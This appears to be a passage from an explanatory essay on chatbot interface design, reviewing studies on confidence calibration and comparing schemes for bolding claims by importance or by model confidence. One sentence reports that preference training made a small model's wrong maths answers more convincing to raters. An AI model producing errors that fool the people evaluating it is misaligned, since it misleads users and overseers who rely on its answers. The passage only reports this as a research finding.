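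Other researchers try to match a model's words to its internal confidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* does this in two stages. The first trains the model to give each sentence a confidence score that matches how often it gives the same information when it answers the same question repeatedly. In the second, another model rewrites the answer with hedges that fit the scores. A developer can change the style of the hedges without repeating the first stage, and could presumably use formatting instead of hedges.

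*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also adjusts the wording after the model has written its answer. It acknowledges that the adjusted wording can't be better calibrated than the confidence signal allows.

The two-stage method aims mainly for "faithful" calibration, meaning that the model expresses as much confidence as it has, whether or not it is right. A model that answers "1911" every time would be faithful if it put the date in bold. Yona and colleagues argue that faithful calibration is worth having. "I am confident" would then mean that the model would probably give the same answer again, and its remaining confident errors would be "honest mistakes". Readers would also have a sign of when the model is guessing. But a model can repeat the same false date a hundred times, and readers may well take bold to mean that the date is correct.

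### Do models know when they are wrong?

*Justified or Just Convincing?* presents the main obstacle. In it, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model's explanation helps a rater tell if its answer is right. They sorted answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether a rater had judged it correctly without the explanation. They measured raters' accuracy with the explanation in each group and averaged the four results, so guessing would score about 0.5. This average gives wrong answers as much weight as right ones, so a rater who accepts every answer scores poorly.

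Zhu and colleagues took the answers a model was least confident in and had them rewritten to sound unsure. They tried three measures of confidence and varied the share of answers they rewrote from none to all. In most settings, rewriting all or none of the answers worked best, and the improvement was usually below 0.02. If confidence were a good guide to errors, rewriting only some of the answers should have worked best. The researchers conclude that models' confidence often doesn't show which of their answers are wrong.

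This is a serious problem for any plan to bold by confidence, but the test has limits. The raters were language models, which agreed moderately with 19 students when Zhu and colleagues compared them on 40 maths problems. The hedging also covered the whole explanation, while bold can pick out one claim. The improvement could have been small because the confidence scores were poor or because the raters took too little notice of the hedging.

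Changing the style of the explanations didn't help consistently either. Putting the reasoning into numbered steps changed the average by between −0.047 and +0.037, depending on the model and the questions. Preference training may even make errors harder to spot. After one small model had preference training on school maths problems, the raters' accuracy fell from 0.717 to 0.602 on the wrong answers that had fooled them without an explanation.

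Outside information did help with factual questions. The researchers had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each claim in an explanation, then had the explanation rewritten to flag the doubtful claims. This raised the average for all three models tested, by 0.026 to 0.086. The raters could therefore use flags when they contained information that the original model lacked.

Other research suggests that a model's own confidence is more useful than Zhu and colleagues' result implies. Yona and colleagues reviewed studies of factual questions and found that the AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing. That is still too low for a model to withhold its errors without also withholding many correct answers. Even at 0.85, their simulated model would have to withhold about 28% of its correct answers to reach the 5% target.

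Bold could still be useful even if some bold claims were wrong. Suppose 90% of a model's claims are right, its confidence scores separate right claims from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.80, and the interface bolds the half of the claims with the highest scores. If the scores of right and wrong claims follow bell curves of equal width, about 97% of the bold claims would be right, compared with 83% of the plain ones. That difference would help a reader with time to check only a few claims decide which to check. But about one in seven errors would still be in bold, and a reader who took bold as proof would miss them.

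Stated confidence can do better on easy material. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two families of models 100 trivia questions and got AUCs of 0.956 and 0.937. The models made only nine and eight errors, so these figures are imprecise. Among 100 claims from biographies, which are closer to an ordinary chatbot answer, confidence differed only modestly between supported and contradicted claims.

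Asking again didn't always expose a mistake. For one model, four of the nine errors appeared again in all three extra answers, and for the other model, two of the eight did. The stated confidence was also somewhat unstable. When the researchers asked for it again in equivalent words, it crossed an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of the answers. If an interface used that threshold to decide what to bold, some claims would gain or lose bold for no reason a reader could see.

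### Three ways to use bold

A developer could keep bold for importance and add a separate mark for doubt, use bold only to show confidence, or bold important claims only when the model is confident in them. The table applies each option to the library answer, using a confidence threshold of 90%.

| Option | Closing time (important, 60%) | Age of building (unimportant, 97%) | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
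| Bold for importance, separate mark for doubt | Bold, marked as doubtful | Plain | Readers have to learn a second mark |
| Bold for confidence | Plain | Bold | Bold no longer leads to the answer |
| Bold only if important and sure | Plain | Plain | Plain text can mean unimportant or doubtful |

The separate mark seems the best of the three. Readers can still find the closing time at a glance, and they see the doubt in the same place. It also lets bold keep the meaning the web standard gives it. The car experiment supports marking the doubtful figure, though the orange highlights in *Hide or Highlight* show that this doesn't always work. Nearly half the facts in those biographies were wrong, so orange covered a lot of the text. A mark may work better if it appears on only a few claims that matter.

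Using bold to show confidence has the weakest support. Highlighting the reliable parts in blue didn't improve people's judgments. Neither the bolding rule nor a simple confidence threshold accounts for what the reader wants to know.

Leaving uncertain claims unbolded is the easiest option to introduce, because readers don't have to learn anything new. It would remove some misleading emphasis, but it could also make a warning easy to miss. Suppose a model is 70% sure that a medicine is dangerous with alcohol. The reader should see that warning first and know that it is uncertain. Plain text doesn't make the warning stand out or show the uncertainty, but bold with a mark of doubt can do both. Nobody seems to have compared the options in an experiment.

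Bold could also depend on an outside check instead of the model's confidence. Google's systems can run a similar check on the enlarged words in featured snippets. If a chatbot bolded a claim only after software had found it in a reliable source, a reader who took bold as a sign of checking would be partly right. But the bold would be only as reliable as the check, and important claims that the software couldn't confirm would lose their emphasis.

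### What readers would have to be told

People don't agree on what a chatbot's confidence means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users. Some understood a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from its source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked: "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the same interview.

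Bold has no obvious meaning here either. One interviewee, aged 17, suggested that a chatbot could put its less certain parts in bold, with the instruction "bolded parts, please fact-check". This is the opposite of the bolding rule and makes just as much sense. Colours are less ambiguous, but still not entirely clear. Do and Geyer first used yellow for both reliable and unreliable text, then changed the unreliable parts to orange after people in a small preliminary study recommended different colours.

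Readers would therefore need to know what each mark means, what plain text means, how often marked claims are right and whether anyone has checked them. With a separate mark for doubt, the notice might read like this (the figures are invented):

> Bold shows what matters most for your question. A dotted underline means the model is less sure. In our last test, 60% of underlined claims and 95% of the others were correct. Nobody has checked this answer.

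The company would have to get those percentages from an audit like the one described earlier, and repeat it whenever the model changed. A single figure for all topics could also mislead. If the model were right about 98% of recipes and 80% of drug doses, an average of 95% would make its answers about doses seem more reliable than they are.

Even a clear notice might not reach everyone who reads the answer. People paste chatbot answers into emails and reports, often keeping the bold but losing the notice. A dotted underline may also be lost, since markdown has no standard notation for it. The next reader would then see a closing time in bold, with no sign that the model was unsure of it.
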